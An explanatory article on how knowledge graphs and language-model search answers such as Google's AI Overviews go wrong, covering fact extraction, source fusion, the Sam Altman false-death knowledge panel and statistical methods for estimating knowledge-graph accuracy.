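# Factual errors in generated and knowledge-graph search answers

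## Two ways a search page answers a question

A search engine can answer a factual question in two ways. It can look the answer up in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, or it can have a language model write the answer, usually from web pages the engine has just retrieved. Google does both, often on the same results page. Both kinds of answer are sometimes wrong, but for different reasons, and readers have different ways of catching the errors.

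Older search engines matched the words of a query against the words of web pages and returned a ranked list of links. The reader opened a few of them and worked out the answer. An engine that prints an answer does that last step for the reader, which saves time but leaves less reason to open the pages where a mistake would show.

### Stored facts

A knowledge graph is built around entities, which are particular people, places or things rather than the words used for them. Google's launch announcement of May 2012, *Introducing the Knowledge Graph*, explained the idea with the query "taj mahal". A keyword engine treats the query as two words, but a person might mean the monument, a Grammy-winning musician, a casino in Atlantic City or the nearest Indian restaurant. A knowledge graph has a separate entry for each. Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that volunteers maintain, lists the city of Caracas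 as Q1533 and Lou Donaldson's album *Caracas* as Q5037560, so the shared name cannot cause a fact about the city to be attached to the album.

Each fact about an entity is a triple of subject, property and value, such as (Velázquez, date of birth, 1599). The value can itself be an entity, as in (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie). The word "graph" refers to the network these links form, with each entity as a point and each triple as an arrow that a program can follow from one point to the next.

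Answering "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?", an example from Google's help page, takes only one arrow. The engine identifies the entity and the property, then looks up the value. Google often shows such facts in a knowledge panel, a box beside or among the results with a picture, a short description and key facts about the entity. The facts come from public sources such as Wikipedia, from data that Google licenses (sports scores, stock prices, weather) and from people and organisations who supply information about themselves. A fact's provenance is the record of where it came from.

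### Generated text

A language model is a large neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given "The capital of Venezuela is", the model assigns a high probability to "Caracas". It writes by adding a word to the text, predicting again from the longer text, and repeating this until it has a sentence or a page. A generated answer is text that a model writes in reply to a query.

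A language model has no entry for Venezuela with a field for its capital. The association is spread over billions of numerical parameters, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. Hogan, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* that when a knowledge graph returns something wrong, its maintainers can usually trace the error to the data that went in and correct it there. A language model, however, can produce a statement that nothing in its training text supports, and there is no single entry to correct. Such errors are most likely on obscure subjects, about which the model has seen little text.

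Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy. The system runs a search, adds the relevant passages to the model's input alongside the question, and has the model answer from them. A model that finished training last year has nothing in its parameters about last night's football match, but with a match report in its input it can give the score. The search also provides a list of pages that the answer can cite, which a model using only its parameters lacks.

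### The same question by both routes

Hogan and colleagues show the difference with a question about the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science: "Which Turing Award winners were born in Latin America?" This is harder to answer than how tall the Eiffel Tower is, because it requires combining facts about who won the prize, where each winner was born, and which places belong to Latin America. In January 2025 the only correct answer was Manuel Blum.

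The paper includes a toy knowledge graph about Blum. Simplified, the part that matters here is four triples:

- (Manuel Blum, won, Turing Award)
- (Manuel Blum, born in, Caracas)
- (Caracas, part of, Venezuela)
- (Venezuela, part of, Latin America)

None of them states that Blum was born in Latin America, so the query describes a path. It matches every entity that won the Turing Award and has a "born in" arrow that leads, through any number of "part of" arrows, to Latin America. Starting at Blum, the program follows "born in" to Caracas, "part of" to Venezuela and "part of" again to Latin America, and returns his name. The query must allow any number of "part of" steps because a graph may record one winner's birthplace as a city and another's as a country. It doesn't match a winner born in Italy, since no chain of "part of" arrows from Italy ends in Latin America.

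The result is complete only with respect to the graph. If the triple about Caracas were deleted, the same query would return an empty list. The demonstration is also somewhat favorable to the graph, because the data are a handful of facts chosen for the purpose and an expert wrote the query in a formal language. People who use search engines type ordinary English, and Hogan and colleagues remark that search engines returned only patchy lists for requests like this one, even when the engines used knowledge graphs.

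They also put the question to three language models, which they call state of the art but do not name. Each gave a different wrong answer.

One model named Adolfo Guzmán-Arenas, "born in Guatemala", and listed him as sharing the 2002 Turing Award with Manuel Blum. Guzmán-Arenas never won the award, and Blum won it in 1995. Another model listed two winners born in Latin America, Blum and Silvio Micali, but gave Micali's country of birth as Italy in the same reply. The third model's answer was that, as of its last update, no Turing Award winner had been born in Latin America.

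Three replies are too few to give an error rate, but they show why error rates are hard to compare. If each reply is marked as a whole, the score is none out of three. Marked statement by statement, though, the Micali reply does rather well, since he did win the award, he was born in Italy, and Blum was born in Venezuela. Only its opening line, that two winners were born in Latin America, is false. The reply that found no winners contains only one statement, which is false.

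Retrieval does not always help with questions of this sort. Hogan and colleagues asked a model with web access which Fellows of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the society that gives the Turing Award, were born in Latin America. The model searched five sites and returned three names, including Blum's, but none of the three was on the ACM's official list of Fellows. The list showed four people for Latin America, though that count is only a rough answer key because the ACM's region need not be a Fellow's region of birth. For Europe, where the official list had 201 Fellows, the model gave five correct names and added none when the researchers pressed it for a complete list.

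### From the Knowledge Graph to AI Mode

Google's Knowledge Graph started in 2012 with more than 500 million entities and 3.5 billion facts; by May 2020 Google counted over 500 billion facts about five billion entities. During the 2010s Google also introduced featured snippets, which are passages copied from a single web page and shown above the results, and so are neither stored facts nor generated text. In 2023 Microsoft and Google opened their chatbots, Bing Chat and Bard, to the public. Generated answers then moved onto the ordinary results page with AI Overviews, which combine material from several pages. Google began rolling these out in the United States on 14 May 2024, according to TechTarget. Google introduced AI Mode in March 2025 in *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*. AI Mode gives a generated response in place of the usual page and takes follow-up questions. It began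 as an opt-in experiment, was extended to all US users that May in Google's *AI in Search*, and expanded globally in October. AI Overviews passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026), and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put AI Mode above one billion.

Those totals reflect reach more than preference. AI Overviews appear without users asking for them, and Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says users cannot turn the feature off, though they can filter a results page down to plain links. People mostly choose to use AI Mode, and its share is smaller, at 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb cited in Goodwin (2026), *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.

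The two routes overlap in these products. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that a customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, generates AI Overviews "in tandem" with the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph. AI Mode breaks a question into several searches, runs them simultaneously over the web and Google's own data, including Knowledge Graph facts, and writes one response from the results. Google also trained the AI Mode model to fetch facts from the graph and add them to its claims.

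A date of birth in a generated answer may come from a knowledge-graph triple, a web page or the model's parameters, and the sentence reads the same in each case. An error rate for AI Overviews therefore covers all three sources and doesn't measure how a language model performs on its own. The mixing is also increasing. In October 2026, Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that, according to Pichai, the company is combining both of its generated-answer products with ordinary search results in a single product.

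### Truth, support and silence

People who call a search answer unreliable may mean that it is false, that its sources don't support it, or that the system should not have answered at all. Studies of search answers measure all three, sometimes under the same name.

A false statement is a factual error, whatever produced it. For example, a knowledge panel may give the wrong birth year, or a generated paragraph may say that someone won a prize they never won.

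Whether a source supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. Suppose a generated answer states that Blum was born in Caracas and links to a page about his research that never mentions his birthplace. The claim is true but unsupported, and a reader who follows the link cannot confirm it. If the linked page instead gives the wrong birthplace and the model repeats it, the claim is supported but false. Stored facts can fail in the same way, since a triple may cite a book that is mistaken.

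The word "hallucination" blurs this distinction. Here it means a statement that the model produced without support in its sources or in fact, like the award to Guzmán-Arenas. In its 2025 document on AI Overviews, Google uses it for any inaccurate information that a model presents confidently. Google argues there that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate as other chatbots might, because it designed them to show only information that high-quality web results support. Even if the design works perfectly, it ensures only that the information has support, so an overview could still misinform the reader by repeating a mistake from a high-quality page.

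A system abstains when it gives no answer because it lacks one or is not confident enough. A knowledge graph abstains almost by default, since if it has no matching triple, the reader just gets the list of links. A language model will generate text in response to nearly any input unless its makers train it, or build the system around it, to abstain. Hogan and colleagues give the example "When did John F. Kennedy commit suicide?" and note that models often answer such questions despite the false premise. Google says its policy is to show AI Overviews only where it has high confidence in the quality of the response, and to limit them on "data voids", subjects with little good material on the web. Its help page still warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

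Abstention is easy to confuse with a negative answer. The model that found no Latin American winners made a false claim; it would have abstained if it had replied that it could not tell. Similarly, a fact missing from a knowledge graph counts by convention as unknown, which researchers call the open-world assumption. An engine that displayed "none" for an empty result would turn a gap in the data into a factual error.

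How to interpret a system's error rate also depends on its coverage, the share of questions it answers rather than abstains from. A system that answers ten questions out of a hundred, all correctly, makes no errors but has only 10% coverage. One that answers all hundred and gets ninety right makes ten errors but gives eighty more correct answers. Most people would choose the second system to look up the year a film came out, but they might well prefer the first for the dose of a medicine.

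## How a knowledge-graph answer is made and where errors enter

To store a fact such as a date of birth, a search engine collects it, attaches it to an entity and, if sources disagree, chooses a value. When a query arrives, the engine works out which fact the reader wants, looks it up and displays it. An error can enter at any of these six steps. Google describes its current system only in outline, so most of the detail about the early steps comes from work its researchers published about a decade ago.

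### Collecting facts

The engine extracts candidate triples from any source that states facts about entities, and records where each triple came from. Some sources need little processing. Wikidata already stores triples, and a licensed feed of football results has a labelled field for the score. According to Google's *About knowledge panels*, partners supply data on subjects such as films and music, which Google combines with information from the open web.

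Triples are harder to extract from ordinary prose. The sentence "Tom Cruise is an American film actor and producer" contains three, one for nationality and two for profession, but it doesn't include the word "nationality". A program called an extractor has to recognise the pattern, which it learns from examples. Given a list of couples known to be married, it finds sentences that mention both partners, notes the wording and looks for the same wording around other names.

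Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, ran 12 extractors over more than a billion web pages and got 1.6 billion distinct triples. They estimated that about 30% were correct by checking them against Freebase, a public knowledge graph with many human-verified facts. They traced 25 of the false triples by hand and found that some had more than one fault. In 11, the extractor had misread which words made up the fact, for example by taking part of an album's name for the artist. Eleven had the wrong entity, and five had the wrong property, such as editor in place of author. Only one repeated a false statement from the web page itself. The sample is small, but it suggests that the software caused far more of the errors than the web did.

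The same extraction framework was right 18% of the time on ordinary web pages, 25% on newswire and 78% on Wikipedia, which helps explain why Wikipedia is an attractive source.

A single source can also introduce many errors at once. Dong's 2014 talk, also titled *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, includes 630 triples from one website that all gave 18 February 1986 as a date of birth. All were wrong because the date was a default value. Sources can disappear, too. Search Engine Roundtable reported in February 2026 that Google was losing the CIA World Factbook, the US government's almanac of countries, as a source for the Knowledge Graph. Unless another source replaces it, figures such as a country's population will gradually go out of date.

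### Matching names to entities

Next, the engine replaces each name in a candidate triple with the identifier of an entity. "Tom Cruise" and "Thomas Cruise Mapother IV" should lead to the same entry. If they lead to two entries, each will hold only some of the facts about him.

The opposite mistake merges two entities into one. In one error that Dong and colleagues traced, an extractor had attached a fact about the Broadway show *Les Misérables* to the novel. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) gives an example involving people, a triple naming Kenya as Barack Obama's place of birth. The triple may have come from a false statement on a spam site, or from software that mistook him for his father. Errors in a knowledge panel built on a merged entry are hard to detect, because every fact in it may be true of one of the entities and have a good source.

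Sometimes the software mistakes a phrase for a name. The sentence "The county was named for Salmon P. Chase" produced a triple in which Chase's namesake was an entity called "The County". Dong reported in a talk that a single extractor produced 4,878 triples of this pattern, 99.8% of them wrong.

In November 2026 Google appears to have removed many entries that were prone to such confusion. Barnard (2026), in *Google's November Knowledge Graph update dropped 10% of person entities overnight*, found that most of the removed entries were ambiguous or poorly defined, while established identities stayed. The 10% figure comes from a firm that sells knowledge-panel services and benefits when people worry about losing their panels. If the figure is about right, Google gave up some coverage, but the people it removed no longer have panels in which it could show someone else's facts.

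### Choosing between conflicting sources

Once the triples share identifiers, the engine can gather every candidate value for, say, one person's employer, and try to settle on the true one. Researchers call this fusion. The simplest method is a vote. Dong's talk illustrates it with three sources that list where five database researchers work:

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
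| Jagadish | Michigan | AT&T | Michigan |
| DeWitt | Microsoft | Microsoft | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Franklin | UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley | Maryland |

A majority vote settles every row except Carey's, where each source lists a different employer. The other four rows help indicate which source to trust. Source 1 agrees with the majority in all four, source 2 in three and source 3 in two, so a program that weights votes by accuracy picks source 1's answer, UC Irvine.

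In the Bayesian version of this method, a value that only one source supports gets a weight proportional to A/(1 − A), where A is that source's accuracy. If the three sources were right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, the weights would be 9, 2.3 and 1, and UC Irvine would get about 73% of the probability shared among the three employers. Since nobody knows the accuracies in advance, the program first guesses them, uses the guesses to rate the values, recalculates each source's accuracy from those ratings and repeats.

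The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, but websites often copy from each other, so a mistake on one site can collect many votes. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, designed a method for finding true values when some sources copy. Extractors create a similar problem when they misread many pages in the same way. Dong's talk reports 2,481 extractions giving Obama's nationality as American and 2,087 giving it as Kenyan, so a raw count would have been fairly close. Some of the pages behind the Kenyan extractions did claim he was Kenyan, but others did not, including a Ugandan newspaper's report of his remarks about a Kenyan election. After weighing the sources and the likelihood that each extraction was faithful, the system gave "USA" a probability of 1 and "Kenya" a probability of 0.

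Sources can disagree without any of them being wrong. Obama was born in Honolulu, in Hawaii and in the United States, and a program that accepts only one value must reject two true ones. Dates can cause the same problem. Dong's talk gives the date of birth in Wikipedia and the Knowledge Graph for Anne Hyde, the first wife of James II of England, as 12 March 1637. A birthday blog had 22 March 1638, which Dong counts as a mistake.

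The two dates may well be the same day. England still used the Julian calendar, then ten days behind the Gregorian, and started its year on 25 March, so 12 March 1637 in the English calendar is 22 March 1638 in the Gregorian. A field that holds a single date cannot include this explanation. Google does not promise to add one, since its Knowledge Graph policy allows it to decline to act on facts that are "reasonably disputed".

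### Knowledge Vault

Knowledge Vault, the Google research project behind the 1.6 billion triples, is the best-documented attempt to do all this at the scale of the web. Its purpose was to improve coverage. In October 2013, 71% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth and 75% had no recorded nationality. Volunteers tend to fill in well-known facts about well-known people, so the researchers wanted software to find the rest.

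Knowledge Vault took about 1.2 billion triples from the layout of web pages, 330 million from prose, 140 million from machine-readable labels that site owners had added, and 9.4 million from tables, with some overlap. For each triple, a fusion program received two numbers per extractor, its average confidence and the square root of the number of sources in which it had found the triple. The square root limits the effect of repetition, so 100 sources count as 10. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each property because an extractor that is good at finding birthplaces may be poor at finding employers.

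The system also used a prior, an estimate of how likely a triple is to be true before considering evidence from the web. It learned this from facts already in Freebase. One method looked for paths through the graph that predict a missing fact. For example, two people with a child in common are often married, and people tend to go to the same college as their siblings (that rule was right 55% of the time). A neural network trained on the same facts did about as well.

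The prior can greatly change the probability of a triple, such as the one stating that the hockey player Barry Richter attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Two web pages implied this indirectly, and from them the extractors gave the triple a probability of only 0.14. Adding the prior raised it to 0.61, because Freebase recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison. The inference is sensible, but it would equally favour Madison for a local player who had studied elsewhere.

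The researchers then adjusted the scores so they could be read as probabilities. In a well-calibrated system, about 90% of the triples given a probability of 0.9 are true, and this was roughly the case in the researchers' test. Knowledge Vault stored all 1.6 billion triples with their probabilities, including the doubtful ones. Of these, 324 million had a probability of 0.7 or more, and 271 million had 0.9 or more, the threshold for what the paper calls "confident facts". The extractors alone had given only about 100 million triples a probability above 0.9. About a third of the 271 million were not yet in Freebase.

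A probability of 0.9 would still be too low for a search page, since one such fact in ten would be wrong. Dong said in the talk that the Knowledge Graph had to be 99% accurate. Knowledge Vault was also not the main source of what Google displayed at the time. The 2014 paper lists 18 billion facts in the Knowledge Graph and describes it as relying on human curation and structured sources.

The calibration also depends on how the triples were labeled true or false. If Freebase had any value for an entity and property, the researchers counted every other value as false, and if it had none, they left the triple out of the test. They checked this method by having human raters label a sample. The chance that the system would rank a random true triple above a random false one was 0.959 with Freebase's labels and 0.869 with the raters'.

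The companion paper on fusion found that Freebase, used as the answer key, could also mark correct triples as false. Dong and colleagues applied a different fusion method to the extracted triples and examined 20 that the system rated as certain but Freebase marked as false. Ten were correct, and eight were extraction errors, typically one or two extractors making the same mistake on many pages. In one case Freebase was wrong, and in the last, many web pages contradicted Freebase and both values seemed plausible.

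### Interpreting the query and looking up the value

When someone types a question, the engine has to match names to entities again, with only a few words of context. "Who wrote *Les Misérables*?" could refer to the novel or the musical, which have different writers. The engine must also match the wording to a property, so that "who runs Google" leads to the chief executive rather than the owner. If it gets either match wrong, it can retrieve an accurate fact that answers a different question.

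The lookup takes the entity and the property and returns whatever the graph holds. If the graph holds nothing, the engine can decline to answer, but a partial list is riskier. According to Dong and colleagues, Freebase often named only the top five or so actors in a film, although most films have a cast of 10 to 20. A reader who assumed the list was complete would wrongly conclude that the other actors were not in the film.

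A value can also be out of date. The Knowledge Vault paper uses Google's own chief executive as an example: Eric Schmidt held the post from 2001 to 2011, and Larry Page held it when the paper came out. Sundar Pichai has since replaced Page, so a triple naming Page as chief executive was correct in 2014 but has become false without being changed. Freebase could attach start and end dates to some facts, but Knowledge Vault could not yet. The researchers pointed out that the date of a web page is a poor substitute because it does not show how long a fact stays true.

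### Displaying the answer

Finally, the engine puts the value into readable form. Knowledge Vault could answer a query about Obama's birthplace with several places and a probability for each, but a knowledge panel usually shows one value without showing how close the decision was.

Panels also combine material from different sources. According to its help page, Google gathers some images automatically from across the web, while the facts may come from a data partner or the person concerned. A panel could therefore show a stranger's photograph beside correct facts, and editing the facts would not fix the photograph.

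Some panels now also contain generated text. Wikify, writing in the Wikipedia newsletter *CONFIRMED*, found that Google had begun using AI to write the short overviews in panels about actors, musicians and other celebrities, where it had previously copied a sentence or two from Wikipedia. The overview for the actor Patricia Arquette cited Wikipedia, Encyclopaedia Britannica and a profile that ChatGPT had written for a site called ThisResumeDoesNotExist. Wikify criticized the overview's gushing tone and poor choice of source but did not identify a false statement in it. Still, readers can no longer assume that everything in a knowledge panel is a stored fact or a copied passage.

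### How Google showed Sam Altman as dead

On 12 August 2026 Google's knowledge panel for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave that day as the date of his death. He was alive. Kelsey Vlamis reported the error in Business Insider the same day, and Kolbe, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life*, covered it for Wikipedia's own newspaper. The technology site tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* gives the sequence, in Coordinated Universal Time:

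- **09:47** An editor rewrites the opening of Altman's Wikipedia biography to claim that he had been assassinated in Seattle that day.
- **10:29** A volunteer reverses the edit, 42 minutes later.
- **12:36** A user posts a screenshot of the panel with the false date of death.
- **12:39** A second account puts the date back into the article, and volunteers remove it within minutes.

Several hours later, Google said on X that the date was no longer appearing, that it was "not a manual change by Google", and that vandalism of public sources can affect what Search shows (McNeal, 2026, *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*). The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, said that volunteers had reversed the false edits within 1 to 43 minutes and that they deal with most vandalism within ten minutes. Wikipedia also restricted editing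 of the page to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits.

Google did not name Wikipedia in its statement and has not published how it obtained the date, but the timing makes Wikipedia the likely source. If so, the early steps worked correctly, because the software accurately read the date in the article and attached it to the right Sam Altman, and the error was in the article itself.

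Fusion might have stopped the error, but a false date of death is hard for it to catch. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024), a survey, describes a distinction between contradictions, where sources give different values, and conflicts between a value and a blank. A living person's date of death is blank in every source, so no other date contradicted the vandal's, whereas a false date of birth would have contradicted the true one.

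The panel still described Altman as "CEO of OpenAI", which was a clue to the error. In *The correction runs on a different clock*, the blogger onyxdigital proposes that search engines should confirm a death with at least one independent source and never display one alongside a current job. The first rule would probably have caught this error, but it would also briefly delay true reports of deaths. The second could delay them for longer, because a dead executive's old job title may remain in the graph for some time.

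The panel also took longer to correct than the article. The screenshot appeared about two hours after the first reversal, though the user may have taken it earlier. Wikipedia timestamps every edit, but onyxdigital points out that Google publishes no such record for its panels, so nobody outside the company can tell how long the false date stayed up.

The same thing had happened before. In December 2023, after a hoax on Wikipedia, Google showed that the rapper Eminem had died in Madison, Wisconsin (PhoneArena, *Last weekend Google spread the date that Eminem died*). Newsweek reported that the same thing happened to the rapper Bia, with the same date of death. On 31 May 2018, somebody added "Nazism" to the ideologies listed in the California Republican Party's Wikipedia article. An editor removed the word within a minute, according to Poynter (2018), but it still reached Google's results. Google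 told Poynter that its systems catch vandalism before it affects search results, but that errors occasionally get through. Quick corrections on Wikipedia can't prevent all of these errors, because Google may copy a page before it is corrected.

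## How accurate knowledge graphs are

Cases like Sam Altman's show that stored facts can be wrong, but not how often. Wikidata alone held about 1.5 billion statements in 2024, according to *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024). That is too many to check individually, so researchers estimate the error rate by checking a sample, which must be chosen without singling out suspicious facts.

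### Estimating accuracy from a sample

The accuracy of a knowledge graph is the share of its triples that are true. To estimate it, researchers draw triples at random, have people look up each one and mark it true or false, and report the proportion marked true. If people mark 372 of 400 triples true, the estimate is 93%.

A different 400 triples would probably have given a slightly different number, so the estimate needs a margin of error. At the usual 95% confidence level, the standard formula is

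1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the estimated accuracy and n is the number of triples. For 93% and 400 triples the margin is 2.5 percentage points, which gives a confidence interval from 90.5% to 95.5%. If researchers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the graph's true accuracy.

The formula for the margin of error does not include the size of the graph, so a sample of 400 triples gives as precise an estimate of accuracy for a billion facts as for a million. Halving the margin requires four times as many triples.

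The formula is also unreliable near 100%, where makers of knowledge graphs hope to be. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, give the example of someone who draws 30 triples from a graph that is 90% accurate and finds no errors. The chance of this is about 4%. Since p is then 1, the margin is zero, and the formula gives an accuracy of exactly 100% with no uncertainty. Marchesin and Silvello recommend the Wilson interval instead, which runs from about 89% to 100% for 30 correct triples out of 30. For 372 out of 400, it runs from 90.1% to 95.1%, so the choice of formula makes little difference for that sample.

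Both intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the judges are right. Ojha and Talukdar (2016), in *KGEval*, paid crowd workers one cent per fact and first compared their labels with experts' labels on 100 facts. They report a 93% correlation for highly rated workers and 89% for the combined labels of three ordinary ones. If "correlation" here means agreement, the highly rated workers differed from the experts on about seven of the 100 facts. Highly rated workers then found about nine errors per 100 facts in one of the graphs, so mistakes by the judges could have changed that result noticeably.

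### Sampling by entity

Much of the work in judging a triple is identifying the entity it describes. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, give the example of Michael Jordan, who may be the basketball player or the computer scientist. Once a judge has settled on the basketball player and opened a page about him, they can quickly check his date of birth, university and film roles. Gao and colleagues timed their own annotators and estimated that identifying an entity takes about 45 seconds and checking a triple another 25.

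To estimate a knowledge graph's accuracy, researchers sample entities first and then check only a few triples about each. An entity's chance of selection is proportional to its number of triples, so the average of the accuracies found for the selected entities is an unbiased estimate for the whole graph. If every entity were equally likely to be selected, an obscure one with two triples would influence the average as much as a famous one with two hundred.

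Gao and colleagues tried both methods on a graph of films and actors drawn from IMDb and Wikidata. Judging 174 triples about 174 different entities took 3.53 hours and gave an accuracy estimate of 88%, while judging 178 triples about 24 entities took 1.4 hours and gave an estimate of 90%. Each estimate had a margin of error just under five percentage points.

The saving has a statistical cost, because triples about the same entity tend to be right or wrong together. If software has merged two people into one entry, for instance, several of its triples may be wrong for the same reason, and a judge who has found one error learns less from the next. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

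1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of triples checked per entity, and ρ measures how closely the correctness of an entity's triples is related, from 0 for no relation to 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of triples by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose the 400 triples in the earlier example came from 80 entities, five from each, and ρ was 0.2. The design effect would be 1.8, the effective sample size would be 222, and the margin of error would grow from 2.5 points to 3.4.

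The loss of precision was smaller on the film graph. With 178 independent triples and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error would have been about 4.4 percentage points, and Gao and colleagues reported 4.97. Their sample was therefore about as precise as 140 independent triples, a loss that seems worth accepting for a 60% saving in time.

Language models can reduce the work further, but people still need to judge some of the facts. In *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*, Marchesin and Silvello (2024) had models judge facts from DBpedia, a graph that software extracts from Wikipedia. The models did about as well as low-quality human annotators and tended to overestimate the graph's accuracy. In *LLMs as Stratification Signal*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello used the models' judgments to sort facts into groups likely to have similar accuracy,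 and people then judged samples from these groups. This reduced the work of judging by 11% to 54% on real graphs, and the accuracy estimate does not depend on the models being right.

### Published estimates

The most widely reused human judgments come from Ojha and Talukdar's study. They took 1,860 sports facts from NELL, a graph that Carnegie Mellon University software built from web pages, and 1,386 facts on general subjects from YAGO2, whose main source is Wikipedia. Crowd workers judged 91.34% of the NELL facts and 99.20% of the YAGO2 facts correct, which leaves 161 errors in the first set and 11 in the second. The gap fits Google's findings on Knowledge Vault, whose extractors did much better on Wikipedia than on the rest of the web.

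Neither of these two sets was a random sample, so the percentages may not reflect the accuracy of the full graphs. Ojha and Talukdar were testing a way to infer whether one fact is correct from judgments of other facts, so they chose facts connected by logical rules, such as the rule that a team's home stadium is in the team's home city. Facts that fit such rules could well be more reliable than isolated ones. Later papers, including Gao and colleagues', label the sets simply "NELL" and "YAGO", which makes them easy to mistake for the full graphs.

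Other figures for the same graphs are lower. Wang, Ma and Gao (2020), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Validation via Cross-Graph Representation Learning*, cite an estimate of about 50% accuracy for some of NELL's properties. They also give the YAGO project's own estimate of 95%, citing Wikipedia's article on YAGO. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,500 NELL triples, but they kept equal numbers of true and false ones to test error-detection software, so the 50% in that set is not an accuracy estimate.

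Wikidata is the largest open knowledge graph, with over 120 million entities (Zhao and Takeda, 2025, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*). There appears to be no recent estimate of its overall accuracy. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) notes that little was known about the quality of its contents, and examines indirect signs of poor quality such as duplicate entries and missing statements.

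*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) comes closest to a direct check of a knowledge graph's accuracy, though it set out to measure how many obscure facts language models have memorised. It took many of its questions and answers from Wikidata, and in about 120 checks against the web, accuracy varied widely by property. Every river mouth checked was correct, compared with about 95% of founding years, 75% of organisations' founders, 50% of screenwriters and 25% of headquarters.

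These percentages can't support an overall error rate, because they rest on an average of about a dozen checks per property and the facts were picked for their obscurity. The errors themselves are more useful. Wikidata still listed the streaming company Roku's headquarters as Los Gatos, California, although the company moved to San Jose in 2019. It also credited the sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to the foundry that cast it in bronze instead of to Alberto Giacometti. A company's headquarters and chief executive can change, unlike its founding year, so two graphs built with equal care could differ in accuracy just because one holds more facts that can change.

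### Type errors in DBpedia

A computer can check far more triples than people can if it looks only for violations of the graph's own rules. In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) checked about 600,000 DBpedia triples this way to get triples clean enough for a program to turn into sentences.

DBpedia's schema, the rules for how its facts are structured, can specify what type of thing a property's subject and value should be. For example, a birthplace should be a place, so the triple (Ibn al-Tilmidh, birth place, Baghdad) passes this check. The triple (Ibn al-Tilmidh, occupation, Baghdad), which is also in DBpedia, contradicts the schema because a city is not an occupation. The check may be inconclusive if the schema does not specify a type or the entity has none recorded.

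Andrade and colleagues ran it on three groups of entities. Two came from lists of articles that the Wikimedia community thinks every Wikipedia should have, and the third came from randomly selected Wikipedia articles.

| Entities | Triples | Validated | Undecided | Contradict the schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 essential topics | 120,162 | 33% | 50% | 16% |
| About 10,000 essential topics | 575,871 | 36% | 49% | 15% |
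| 1,000 random articles | 5,830 | 48% | 34% | 18% |

These percentages give every triple equal weight, whereas the paper's averages do so for subject categories, so the 171 triples about measurements count as much as the 63,891 about geography. That is why the paper gives an average of only 13% validated for the first group.

The type check rejects some correct triples, so the last column is not an error rate. Two of the researchers labelled 1,243 triples about 50 of the essential topics by hand, and they accepted 123 of the 262 that the check had rejected. They also labelled 208 triples about 50 random entities, and accepted 23 of the 26 that the check had rejected.

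In many of these cases, the schema is at fault. DBpedia's "academic discipline" property expects its subject to be an academic journal, so the triple (Albert Einstein, academic discipline, physics) counts as a contradiction. That property accounted for 14% of the contradictions among the 1,000 essential topics. The schema also expects a river to end at a populated place, which rules out the sea. Zhao and Takeda confirmed similar faults in Wikidata, whose class system contains misclassified entities and overly general links in some subject areas.

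A type check also misses most ordinary factual errors. If DBpedia gave Ibn al-Tilmidh's birthplace as Paris, the triple would pass because Paris is a place.

Overall, the researchers accepted 81% of the triples about essential topics and 95% of those about random entities. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the instructions were to accept any triple that made sense, whether or not it was factually accurate. The researchers also counted doubtful cases as rejected. A plausible but wrong date of birth would therefore have counted as valid, while a true fact recorded under an awkward property might have been rejected. The study is good evidence that DBpedia's schema needs repair, but it doesn't show how many of DBpedia's facts are false.

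### The facts that search engines display

None of these estimates covers the graphs behind Google's or Bing's results. Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have published an error rate for the facts its search engine displays.

The 99% figure that people quote may come from either of two sources. In a 2014 talk, Dong named 99% accuracy as a requirement for Google's Knowledge Graph, rather than a measured result. YAGO2, a different graph, was measured at 99.20%, but only on 1,386 selected facts. Without a published measurement of the facts that knowledge panels display, the claim that they are 99% accurate has no basis, and their actual accuracy may be higher or lower.

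By the Wilson formula, a random sample of about 380 displayed facts with no errors would put the lower end of the interval at 99%. Judging them would take less than eight hours at 70 seconds per fact, the combined time that Gao and colleagues measured. An outsider would find it harder to get a fair sample, because only the search company has the full record of what people search for and which facts they see.

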